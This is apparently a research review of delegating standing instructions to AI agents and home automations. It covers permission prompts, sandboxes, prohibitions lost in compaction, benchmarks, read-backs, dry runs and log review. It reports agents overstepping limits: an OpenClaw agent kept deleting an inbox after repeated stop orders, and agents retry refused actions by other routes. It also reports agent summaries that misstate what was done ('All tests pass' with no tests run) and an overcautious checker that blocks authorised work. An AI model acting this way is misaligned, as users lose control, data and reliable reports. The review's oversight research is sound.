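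*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but it names a script and doesn't list which files the script will change. (Some reports involved both problems.)

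Refusing an agent's request may not prevent the action either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way to do the job after a refusal. This is often useful, but if a user refuses because they don't want a folder deleted at all, the agent could try to delete it with a different command.

One way developers have tried to reduce permission requests is to let commands run freely inside a sandbox and have the agent ask only when it needs something outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut requests in Claude Code by 84%, and warns that the method works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. For the disk instruction, a sandbox that contained the user's whole home folder would remove nearly all the requests, but also nearly all the protection.

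Anthropic's automated check uses a model to judge each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers did, and its rate didn't fall during long sessions. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Such checks can also be too strict. *DelegationBench* cites a test in which models asked to judge an action held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

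People seem to pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. That is reasonable when the user is at a desk, but nobody is there to interrupt a check scheduled to run at night.

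### Stating what must never happen

A prohibition lets the user state a limit once instead of approving each action. Rule platforms made prohibitions hard to express. For example, someone who wants the window closed whenever it rains might write "If it begins to rain, close the window", but this rule does nothing if somebody opens the window while it's already raining.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, let people state the limit itself and had software work out the rules. They first asked 71 owners of smart devices what should always or never be true in their homes, and found that seven sentence templates covered nearly all the answers. AutoTap's users fill in these templates from menus. The software then translates the result into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. "The window is never open while it rains" becomes:

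G(weather.raining → window.closed)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second".

AutoTap then builds a model of every situation the devices can be in. In this example there are four, because it is either raining or dry and the window is either open or closed. The property forbids only one of them, rain with the window open. There are two ways to get there from an allowed situation, and AutoTap writes a rule for each:

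- If it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window.
- If the window opens while it is raining, close the window.

In the model, no device can stop the rain, so AutoTap doesn't suggest stopping it. It also leaves allowed behaviour alone, so the window can still open on a dry day. If the user already has rules, AutoTap checks them and changes only what would break the property.

The researchers randomly assigned 78 people to write either ordinary rules or properties, and each person did 7 of 14 tasks. On every task, a larger share of the property group succeeded, and the difference was statistically significant for five. The largest gains generally came on tasks that needed more than one rule. In one such task, a robot vacuum kept getting stuck on the drawstring of the open curtains. Fewer than 5% of the rule writers covered both ways this could happen, while more than 55% of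 the property writers solved the task.

The researchers based the tasks on properties that people had asked for in the first study, which favours AutoTap. People who wrote properties still made mistakes, and on one task everybody in both groups missed some cases. But AutoTap turned 157 of the 158 correct sets of properties that participants wrote into working rules. The exception required the software to close and lock an oven door at the same moment.

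An agent's user can write a prohibition even more easily, without templates or menus. But AutoTap, like the conflict checkers, needed a fixed list of devices, states and events to search. It also closed the window only just after the forbidden situation began. That delay is acceptable when it lets in a little rain, but software that protects files has to act before the agent deletes them.

### Prohibitions that drop out of long runs

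An agent can lose a written prohibition partway through a job. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." Fortune (2026) reported that she then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox.

Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced Yue's account and described her screenshots on his blog. Over three minutes, Yue sent the agent messages including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and wrote in one of its comments to keep looping until everything old was gone.

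Yue explained that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, and her instruction was lost. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have been a cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said that she had earlier deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

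Experiments support her explanation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke it with the whole conversation in view, but after compaction replaced the conversation with a summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs. Further analysis of five of the models found that they never broke the rule when the summary included it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out.

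Chen used very short summaries, so the 30% may be too high for products that keep more detail. When summaries were limited to 300 words, the models broke the rules in 7% of runs, compared with 28% when the limit was 15 words. Compaction raised violations of local rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of safety norms, such as not revealing passwords, by only 6 points, and the models tended to follow these norms without being told. "Keep everything from my accountant" is a local rule that a model can learn only from the user.

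Summaries seem especially likely to lose prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) analysed 269 constraints that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a plausible reason. A summary naturally covers what the agent has done and what remains, and it can read well without the prohibition.

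An agent may also stop obeying a prohibition that is still in the conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a model that refused a forbidden action at the start of a conversation might do it by the eleventh turn, while still following instructions to do things. Chen, however, found that one model obeyed the rule throughout a moderately long conversation with no compaction. The effect probably varies with the model and the length of the conversation. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, analysed more than 3,100 runs and also found that memory failures, including forgotten constraints, made up a larger share of failures as tasks grew longer.

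Where the user puts a prohibition therefore matters. Chen gave agents the same rule in different places and then compacted the conversation. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, as Yue's was, and by 45 points when it was in the agent's memory. They didn't rise when it was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software kept out of the compaction. According to Ge, OpenClaw adds the file containing the agent's boundaries to this block every time it calls the model, so a prohibition in that file should survive compaction. Chen also brought violations back to zero by having the software copy the rules back into the conversation after each compaction, which added only about 47 tokens.

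These measures keep the prohibition in the model's context, but they don't ensure that the model follows it. Yue's agent continued after she had told it several times to stop.

### Turning an instruction file into checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that enforces instructions with ordinary software. It takes an instruction file for a coding project and turns each rule into a check in four steps:

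1. It splits the file into separate rules but keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" (a testing tool) under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of that part of the program.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense alone.
3. A model sorts the rules by what they restrict: the commands the agent runs, the way it writes code, the structure of the project, or broader design principles.
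4. A coding agent writes a small program to check each rule. For design principles, it writes guidance for a model that can only issue warnings.

ContextCov blocks forbidden commands by putting a stand-in program where the computer will find it before the real one. If the agent tries to run a forbidden command, the stand-in blocks it and names the rule it would have broken. The stand-in passes allowed commands on to the real program. The other checks examine the agent's code and report where it breaks a rule, so that the agent can correct it.

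Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects, for which it produced 788 checks. In one group of runs, the agent had only the instruction file. In another, a second language model reviewed and criticised the agent's work.

| What the agent had | Final work with no detected violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instruction file and a model's criticism | 50.3% | 52.3% |
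| Instruction file and ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks didn't prevent agents from solving the tasks, and they may have helped. The figures for violations need more caution, because Sharma used ContextCov's own checks to measure them. Agents that had received feedback from those checks were bound to do better on them than agents that hadn't. If a check didn't match what the developer meant by a rule, an agent could pass the check and still break the rule. The instruction files may also be tidier than those people write for themselves, because a language model wrote them from the projects' existing documentation.

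When Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, they reported 5,435 possible violations. Human reviewers judged 82.81% of a random sample of 384 to be real, so about one in six was a false alarm. Some false alarms occur because ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing software packages), it blocks three similar tools everywhere in the project, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that developers can fix a false alarm by making the rule more precise, whereas a missed violation may go unnoticed.

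The argument is reasonable for a developer at work, but less so for an unattended agent. A false alarm at 11 p.m. could stop the backup, and the user might not find out until they needed the backup. For jobs like this, the user should test the checks on a few ordinary runs first.

A similar system could protect the files in the disk example if a program can check the prohibition. "Never delete anything in Documents" is easy to check because every file has a location, but "Never delete anything important" would still depend on a model's judgement. Checking commands also leaves gaps, because an agent that can't use the delete command could delete the file with a short script. Sharma says ContextCov is meant to restrain a well-intentioned agent that makes mistakes, not to act as a security barrier.

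The computer's own permissions can limit the agent more strongly in Documents. The user can run the agent under a separate account that can read the folder but not change it. The backup will still work, and the agent can't delete the originals however it interprets its instructions. Downloads is harder to protect, because the agent needs permission to remove files there. It could move them to a holding folder that only the user can empty, but this would free no space until the user had looked through the folder and emptied it.

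## Checking how the system understood the instruction

Permissions limit the damage from a misread instruction but don't reveal the misreading. A user who has made Documents read-only for the agent still doesn't know whether the agent takes "old" to mean a month old or a year old. To find a misreading before it does harm, the user has to see how the system interpreted the instruction. How much the user can see depends on when the system interprets it.

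### Interpreting once or every time

A model can translate an instruction once into a fixed rule, or an agent can interpret the instruction each time it runs. The disk instruction might become the rule "when usage passes 450 GB, delete installers in Downloads that nobody has opened for 90 days". The user can read this rule before it runs and object to the 90 days. If the agent interprets the instruction on each run instead, the user has no rule to read in advance.

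Some errors in a fixed rule, such as a wrong folder, an invented number or a dropped condition, are visible in its text from the start and recur whenever the same situation arises. Reading the text helps less with situations that nobody has thought of, because a rule with a gap looks just like a complete one. An agent may deal sensibly with such a situation, for example a kind of file that didn't exist when the user gave the instruction. But the user can see how the agent interpreted the instruction only from what it does, and one correct result doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct.

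### How well models write rules

*Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes AwareAuto, an early system for writing fixed rules. The researchers tested it on 205 complex requests that people had made with speech and gestures in a real smart home. A language model first wrote each rule in plain language, then converted it into commands for the devices. The system got 188 of the rules right (91.7%). It succeeded on all 16 requests in the vague-wording group and did worst on requests that combined several kinds of difficulty, getting 6 out of 10 right.

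One of its errors was a missing condition. A user said, "Close the curtains for me when I sleep on the sofa at noon", and the rule left out "at noon", so the curtains would also close during an evening nap. Another error occurs only with fixed rules. For "When I read, turn on the light next to me", the system chose the lamp that was beside the user when they gave the instruction, even though the light "next to me" should change as the user moves around. In a third case, the system used the trigger for snapping fingers when it needed to detect applause.

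The overall score probably overstates how well the system works. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few examples to use separate sets for development and testing, and all the examples came from one living room.

Badalov and Yoon's system, FARM, had to choose from a much larger menu of IFTTT functions. Besides the clear and ambiguous requests, they tested requests that needed rarely used functions, and FARM picked both the right trigger and the right action for 70% of those. These scores don't cover the fields, where FARM did much worse. When the researchers checked the claims in its rules, such as the names of fields, against the descriptions it had retrieved, they could verify only 44% to 48%. FARM used a small IBM model, Granite 4.0 Small, which scored higher on the same measure than Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers didn't run the rules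 on IFTTT or test the system with users.

One worked example in the FARM paper shows how a system can fill gaps in a request without the user noticing. The request was "Change light to green if stock price rises." FARM chose a trigger for a rise of a certain percentage in the day's price and entered "Living room" as the light, though the user had mentioned neither. A component that checks finished rules scored this one 0.85 out of 1, above the 0.5 needed to pass. The rule may well have been what the user wanted, but only the user could confirm that.

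*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, is the strictest of these tests. It has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, and 150 of them require an automation. In one, the agent must start a vacuum cleaner and set a fan to high at 2 p.m. each day if the kitchen is above 35 degrees. To pass, a rule must run at the right times, run in the same device states as a reference rule, and leave the home as the reference rule would.

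The researchers tested 13 models in two ways. In one, the model received a full description of the home and answered in a single step. In the other, it began with a list of rooms and devices and used tools to look up the rest.

| Model | Simple commands, using tools | Automations, home fully described | Automations, using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
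| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 65.3% | 49.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 86.7% | 62.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.0% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.3% | 52.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 88.7% | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 91.3% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 89.3% | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57.3% | 38.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% |
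| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.3% | 24.0% | 21.3% |

Every model did worse on automations than on simple commands such as turning on a named light. When the models had tools, automation was the weakest of seven categories for 10 of the 13. Being able to look around the home helped some models and hurt others. When given a full description of the home, Qwen3.5-397B got 66.7% of automations right in small apartments but 46.7% in a home with 135 devices.

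The researchers classified the errors of four models. When the models used tools, two types of error concerned conditions:

| Model | No condition supplied | Condition failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 15 |

An error in the first column means the model gave no usable statement of when the rule should run, which is a larger error than forgetting "at noon". In one such case, a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever someone was there. The model looked up the sensors several times, then stopped to ask about the ones it couldn't find, and never created the rule. The user would have no faulty rule, but might assume the job was done. Errors in the second column are harder to notice because the rule exists and looks finished. These fell to between 4 and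 7 per model when the models had a full description of the home, so partial information may have caused many of them.

The best scores were 91.7% with AwareAuto, 81% with FARM and 70.7% on *SMH-Bench*. The later tests had different tasks and stricter marking, so the lower scores don't show that models got worse. Stronger models have appeared since all three, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and would probably do better. Even so, someone who asks for a rule today has good reason to check it before it runs.

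### The arithmetic of repetition

When an agent interprets an instruction on every run, even a very low error rate adds up. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* each time, and one run's result doesn't affect the next. Over *n* runs:

expected failures = *n*(1 − *p*)

chance of no failures = *p*ⁿ

A nightly task with a 99% success rate fails an average of 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 times a year and has a 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.5% chance of running for a full year without a failure.

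| Success rate per run | Expected failures a year, daily task | Chance of a faultless year |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 11 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 3.7 | 2.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 69% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

A check that runs every 30 minutes runs 17,520 times a year. If it were 99% reliable, it would fail about 175 times a year, and even at 99.99% it would have only about a 17% chance of running for a year without a failure.

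A misinterpretation is much easier to find in a fixed rule than in an agent that interprets the request again each time. Suppose 100 households each ask for a nightly task, and a model translates 99 of the requests into correct rules and one into a wrong rule. Over a year, the household with the wrong rule has 365 failures, and the other 99 have none from misinterpretation. If agents instead interpret the request every night with the same 1% error rate, the expected total is also 365, but nearly every household has a few. The wrong rule fails on the first night, while a household that tries out the agent for a week has a 93% chance of seeing no fault.

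Real failures are unlikely to be independent. An agent might fail every month on an invoice with an unusual layout but never on ordinary invoices. Some users would then have more faultless years than the formula predicts, and others many more failures. Users can't tell from the overall success rate which group they are in.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. To measure consistency, the researchers tested 18 models and counted how often each was right on a single try and how often it was right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

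*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. All five could solve every family of questions when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the ability but didn't apply it every time. A one-off test of an agent is likely to miss this kind of unreliability.

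The 86% does not estimate how often an agent would misread a standing instruction. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the test is harder than a random set of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Such errors matter for an agent that reads scanned invoices but very little for one that copies a folder. Each question also needed only one reply, whereas an agent's run may have dozens of steps.

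### Whether people notice a wrong plan

If a model writes out a rule or plan before acting, the user can check it, but the check helps only if the user notices what is wrong. In a study by Brackenbury and colleagues, participants wrongly predicted what buggy rules would do, even with the full text in front of them. Participants in a later debugging experiment also misread rules that software had written.

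*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested plan review with agents that wrote plans for everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, and then carried them out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether participants could correct the plan, step in while the agent worked, or both. Some participants who could correct the plan overlooked its errors, and some who could step in later let the agent choose a travel itinerary that broke the task's requirements. The researchers suggest that people trusted these plans because they sounded plausible.

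The form of the review also matters. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgements of plans from language models and from conventional planning software. When the model explained its plan, people judged more accurately whether the plan was correct, although their trust hardly changed. When the model could refine its plan, there were signs that people trusted it more, but their judgements were not significantly more accurate. The study was preliminary, but it gives a reason to be wary of a system that revises its plan after a complaint and presents the new version as corrected, since the user may feel reassured without getting better at spotting mistakes.

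AwareAuto's results seem more encouraging. Shi and colleagues asked 10 people to each create five complex rules in a virtual living room, where a panel showed the system's version of each rule in plain language. Of the 50 rules, 38 needed no correction, 48 were right within three rounds, and all were right within five. People rephrased the request when the logic was badly wrong and corrected single details directly. After the system misread where someone was pointing, that person named the device in words from then on.

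But the researchers had told the participants what each rule should do and required them to keep going until it was correct, so they had something to compare the rule with and a reason to keep looking. At home, nobody would tell them that the rule still had a mistake in it. The panel also showed the rule before the system converted it into device commands, so someone who approved "when I applaud" would have had no sign that the system would listen for snapping fingers.

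So review can catch errors, especially when the user has a definite result in mind and the review shows any departures from it. A long plan with an approve button probably does more to raise the user's confidence than to catch errors. An agent that is free to choose its steps can also depart from a correct plan, and departures from the expected or agreed procedure were a common complaint in Mittal and colleagues' collection.

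### Combining words with visible controls

A user who can see and change each part of an interpretation may find errors that they would miss in a paragraph. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, tested this idea with 18 people, mostly data journalists, who made interactive maps. Each person used three tools: one with menus and sliders (direct manipulation); GitHub Copilot, which wrote code from typed requests; and one with both the menus and sliders and a box for typed requests.

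In the combined tool, the model had to turn each request into a list of edits that the user could also have made with the controls, such as choosing a colour scheme. It could not write arbitrary code. The result appeared in the menus immediately, and the user could undo the edits one at a time.

All 18 participants reproduced a published map with the controls alone and with the combined tool. The median times were about five and seven minutes, respectively. With Copilot, nine succeeded within the 30-minute limit. Participants often asked Copilot for large changes, and a request that fixed one part of the map could break another. One participant said, "I felt like I had no control of what was going on."

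When people could either type requests or use controls, they made only 6.14% of their edits by typing. They typed mainly to avoid repetitive work or because they didn't know which control to use. Several learned what each part of the program's code did by watching the code change as they moved a control.

The comparison favours the controls, because the map tool had menus for exactly this kind of map, while Copilot had to write general code. Menus could never cover everything for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer. But most standing instructions share a few parts, such as a trigger, a condition, a folder and a limit. A model could fill in a form with those parts, and the user could correct "90 days" by changing one box. This partly brings back the form that free text replaced, but the user would only have to correct it.

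In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) studied whether people choose sensibly between doing a job themselves and handing it to an assistant. They gave 73 students 16 tasks in a program for managing a website's posts and users. One group used only the ordinary pages, another could also use a chat assistant, and the third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The third group needed about 6 clicks per task, compared with 10 for the first group, but took about as long.

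Dizon and colleagues expected people to do the riskier tasks themselves, but found no sign of this. Students sent the assistant slightly more messages per task for deletions (0.39) than for updates (0.25), although the differences between types of task were not statistically significant. How much someone used the assistant depended far more on the person than on the task. Message counts don't measure how carefully people worded a request or checked the result, and the students had no data of their own to lose. The researchers still sensibly conclude that designers can't rely on users to keep risky tasks away from an agent. They recommend that work done through an agent have previews, confirmations and reversible operations at least as strong as those in the ordinary interface.

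### A structured read-back

The simplest remedy is for the system to repeat the instruction in its own words, but a fluent paraphrase can hide the same gaps as the original. A structured read-back would list each part separately and mark the parts that the user didn't supply. For the instruction to mute notifications, it might look like this:

| Part | The system's interpretation | Source |
|---|---|---|
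| Starts | when a calendar entry marked "busy" begins | the system's reading of "meeting" |
| Only if | the entry doesn't last all day | a guess |
| Does | mutes all notifications, including the agent's own questions | the user's words |
| Ends | restores the earlier setting when the entry ends | a guess |

The last column shows the user where to look first. In FARM's stock example, it would have marked the living room as a guess. A fixed list of parts also makes omissions easier to see. If AwareAuto's rule for the curtains had included "Time: any", the user would have been more likely to notice that "at noon" was missing.

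Ordinary software should produce the read-back from the finished rule. If the model writes it from the user's sentence instead, the read-back may be right even when the rule is wrong, as happened with the reminders in Chan and colleagues' study. Producing a read-back from the rule is straightforward when the rule has fixed fields and harder when it is a long script. An agent that will interpret the sentence again later has no finished rule to read back, so the table would only be a statement of intent.

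A structured read-back takes little enough effort to use every time, but it works only if the user reads it, and none of these studies tested this version. Read-backs and clarifying questions both miss exceptions that neither the user nor the model has identified.

### A dry run on past data

Running a trigger on old readings shows when it would have fired. A dry run of the whole instruction would also show what the system would have done. For the invoice instruction, the system could go through last month's email and list the rows it would have added to the payments sheet, without saving anything. The user might see immediately that one row came from a receipt for something already paid.

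The list should include near misses, such as emails with attachments that the system decided were not invoices. A user who sees only the added rows may not notice that one is missing.

A dry run works best with a fixed script, which gives the same result whenever the data and the state of the computer are the same, so one run on each kind of case is informative. An agent's dry run is only a sample of its behaviour. Assuming independent results, an agent with a 99% success rate would get through 10 test runs without a fault about 90% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the user would need 299 faultless runs in a row.

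A dry run misses any case that isn't in last month's data, and some actions are hard to rehearse. A system can list the files it would delete, but it can't find out how a supplier would respond to an email without sending it. For most home and office tasks, a dry run is probably still the strongest of these checks, because the user only has to judge concrete results.

### Freezing the approved interpretation

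Once the user has approved an interpretation, the system can save it as code instead of having the model reinterpret the instruction each time. This removes the day-to-day variation and makes the other two remedies more useful, because the system will run the same interpretation the user checked.

Software can also check a fixed file for technical faults. *SmartHomeSecure* (2026) describes a tool that combines program analysis with a language model to find and repair errors in Home Assistant files. Researchers tested it on 100 files with planted errors. With three of the four models tested, it found every error and repaired 87% to 93% of them. But the test covered only five common types of error, and a file can pass every technical check and still mute notifications at the wrong time.

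Freezing a script has a drawback, as the reading lamp shows. The script can preserve a detail that should have changed, or fail when a supplier changes the layout of its invoices. An agent might handle both problems, but if it repairs the script by itself, the user hasn't approved the version that runs. The system should keep the old version, show the user what has changed, and repeat the dry run before it uses the new one.

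It makes sense to freeze every part that should be the same each time, not only the timing. For the disk instruction, that includes the folder and the 90 days. The invoice instruction still needs a model to recognise invoices, but code can handle the steps after that. If the model then gets one email wrong, the sheet has one wrong or missing row, and the user can correct it without wondering whether the agent did anything else differently that day.

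## Finding out what went wrong and repairing it

A user can correct a wrong row in the payments sheet in a few seconds. Preventing another is harder, because the user has to work out whether the error came from the trigger, the wording, another instruction or how the model interpreted that email, and then fix the cause. Zhang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of this whole process with trigger-action rules.

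### Debugging in a simulated house

They recruited 30 people online and watched them debug rules for a total of 84 hours in a simulated three-dimensional house with 162 devices. Everyone received the same five sets of rules, each of which almost worked:

- A light came on even when it was already bright.
- A blind opened when it was dark outside.
- A light came on too late in winter.
- A garage door sometimes stayed open.
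- An entrance gate sometimes stayed open at night.

The researchers told participants what the problem was and had them follow a daily routine in the house to see it happen. Ten participants then edited the rules by hand, as they would on a commercial platform. Another ten marked the mistakes on a timeline of past events, and software proposed repairs. For the last ten, the software inferred when the mistakes had happened from what participants did in the house, such as closing a blind that had just opened.

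Zhang and colleagues divided debugging into four stages: identifying the wrong behaviour, finding its cause in the rules, writing a change, and refining the change until it does what the user wants. People who debugged by hand had trouble at every stage. Half of them fully solved the winter light task, which only required setting an earlier time. On each of the other four tasks, at most two out of ten did.

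The most common obstacle was misunderstanding the logic of a single rule, which happened in 21 of the 50 unaided sessions. None of those 21 sessions ended with a complete repair. Some participants added a condition such as "while the clock is 10 p.m." and expected the rule to also run at 10, but it almost never ran because its trigger now had to occur at exactly that time. All the participants had completed a tutorial on events and states, so explaining the difference once was not enough to prevent these misunderstandings.

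In seven sessions, participants assumed that rules affected each other in ways they didn't. To keep the blind closed at night, some added a rule that closed it at 10 p.m., but the original rule could still open it at 11. In 14 sessions, they chose devices that could not solve the problem. Four of the ten didn't realise that the house had an outdoor brightness sensor, which they needed to fix the blind's behaviour.

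Programming experience seemed to help overall, but it could also mislead. Seven participants, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on the garage door because they wanted a loop that would keep checking a sensor, which trigger-action rules don't allow. A rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting anything would have been enough.

### Building repairs from mistakes

Both tools began by having the user choose a device and an action, and say whether the action happened too often (over-automation) or not often enough (under-automation). The software then built repairs in four steps:

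1. It finds the times of the mistakes. In one version, the user clicks on them in the timeline. In the other, the software looks for corrections by hand, such as a shade that someone closed within a minute of its opening automatically.
2. It puts blanks into the existing rules, which allow four kinds of change: adding a condition, removing a condition, adding a rule or removing a rule. A new condition might read "while [device] is [value]".
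3. It replays the recorded history with the blanks in place, and a constraint solver looks for values that would have fixed at least 30% of the mistakes. A missing action counts as fixed if the changed rules would have performed it between 10 minutes before and 5 minutes after the marked time.
4. It scores the repairs and lists the best ones first.

The score is:

score = *U* + *O* − *C* − *N*/4

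Here *U* is the number of missing actions that the repair would have supplied, and *O* is the number of unwanted actions it would have prevented. *C* is the number of other automatic actions it would have cancelled, and *N* is the number of other actions it would have added. Deleting a rule always stops its unwanted actions, but that repair scores poorly if the rule usually works, because *C* is then high. Each extra action lowers the score by only a quarter of a point because people in pilot studies sometimes welcomed extra actions, often at times they had forgotten to mark.

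The replay uses part of Trace2TAP, a system that four of the same researchers published in 2020. Trace2TAP proposes new rules from a record of what people do by hand. If someone turns on a lamp every evening, it might suggest a rule that does so. But it can only add rules, so it can't fix a light that comes on too often. That usually requires changing or deleting the rule responsible.

### Choosing a repair instead of writing one

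The tools helped even people who still misunderstood the rules, because the software supplied the correct logic:

| How participants worked (50 sessions each) | Sessions with confusion about rule logic | Of those, fully solved | Sessions with a misreading | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand | 21 | 0 | 1 | 4 min 54 s |
| Marking mistakes | 23 | 14 | 28 | 10 min 57 s |
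| Letting the software infer mistakes | 20 | 12 | 18 | 5 min 57 s |

Marking mistakes led to significantly better repairs than hand editing on three of the five tasks, and inferring the mistakes did so on one. With only ten people in each group, the study could have missed smaller benefits. Participants also had an easier job than people at home would, because the researchers had told them what was wrong.

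The table also shows a drawback of the tools. Participants reviewed rules instead of writing them, and people often misread rules they hadn't written, for instance by taking the office brightness sensor for the outdoor one. For the window blind, both tools produced a correct repair, but only five or six in ten participants chose it. In 10 of the 100 sessions with the tools, the participant rejected every correct repair. One of them thought an extra condition would make the blind open more often, but it would have kept the blind closed.

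Participants could open a preview of what each repair would have changed in the recorded history, which could have helped them catch some of these errors. They used it in only 9 of the 100 sessions, although the interviewers had explained its purpose. This makes dry runs on past data look less promising, at least when the user has to open them.

Another weakness of inferring mistakes was that it depended on someone being there to correct them. Participants found the garage door and gate open long after the fact, so the software had no immediate correction to detect. It produced a correct repair for the gate in none of the ten sessions. It repaired the garage door rule correctly in five of ten, but only because unrelated routines happened to supply useful events. An agent that works overnight creates the same difficulty, since its user isn't there to correct mistakes as they happen.

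### Reconstructing an agent's run

Suppose an agent clears out the Downloads folder in March, and in May the user can't find an invoice. Before repairing anything, the user has to find out whether the agent deleted it and, if so, which instruction it was following.

The agent's own report is the easiest record to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with logs from 5,115 real coding sessions. The software around the agent logs each tool call as it happens, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's account. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the log.

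Brevity explains much of that gap. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, each of which could match only one action. Few users would want a report with 59 items. The reports were also biased, which is more worrying. The further a run departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the run (the rank correlation was 0.548). In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained no test runs.

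The researchers also had a language model check the agents' claims against the logs. It agreed with a human reader on only 56% of 99 claims, and its errors mostly favoured the agent. The model was a small one from 2025, and a current one would probably do better, but for now the log is much better evidence than a second model's opinion of the agent's report.

Event histories therefore work well for agents as well as rules, and many agent products already keep them. But a log of commands can omit their effects, such as which files a script changed. For the missing invoice, a more useful record would list every file that left the folder, when it left, and which instruction was responsible. That record should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

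Several research tools make logs easier to follow. *Agent ATO* (2026) turns a coding agent's log into a timeline. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes an interactive debugger, which its developers tested with 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which shows errors in red and lets users start a new branch of the run from an earlier step. One user found that his agent had finished its research but failed to produce a web page, and that it needed permission to write files. These tools suit people who already know what a failed command looks like, but someone who only wants to recover an invoice would need something simpler.

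### Whether people find the error

A complete record is useful only if the user spots the relevant part. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company using an agent that operated a web browser. In one task, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of them noticed.

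The researchers then tried other ways of showing people a finished run. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, and they did worst with a flowchart of those steps. A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions seemed to work better, so the final study tested a display built around such a list, with links to the evidence for each item.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. They also found errors faster with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but a tidy display can clearly make people more confident in wrong answers.

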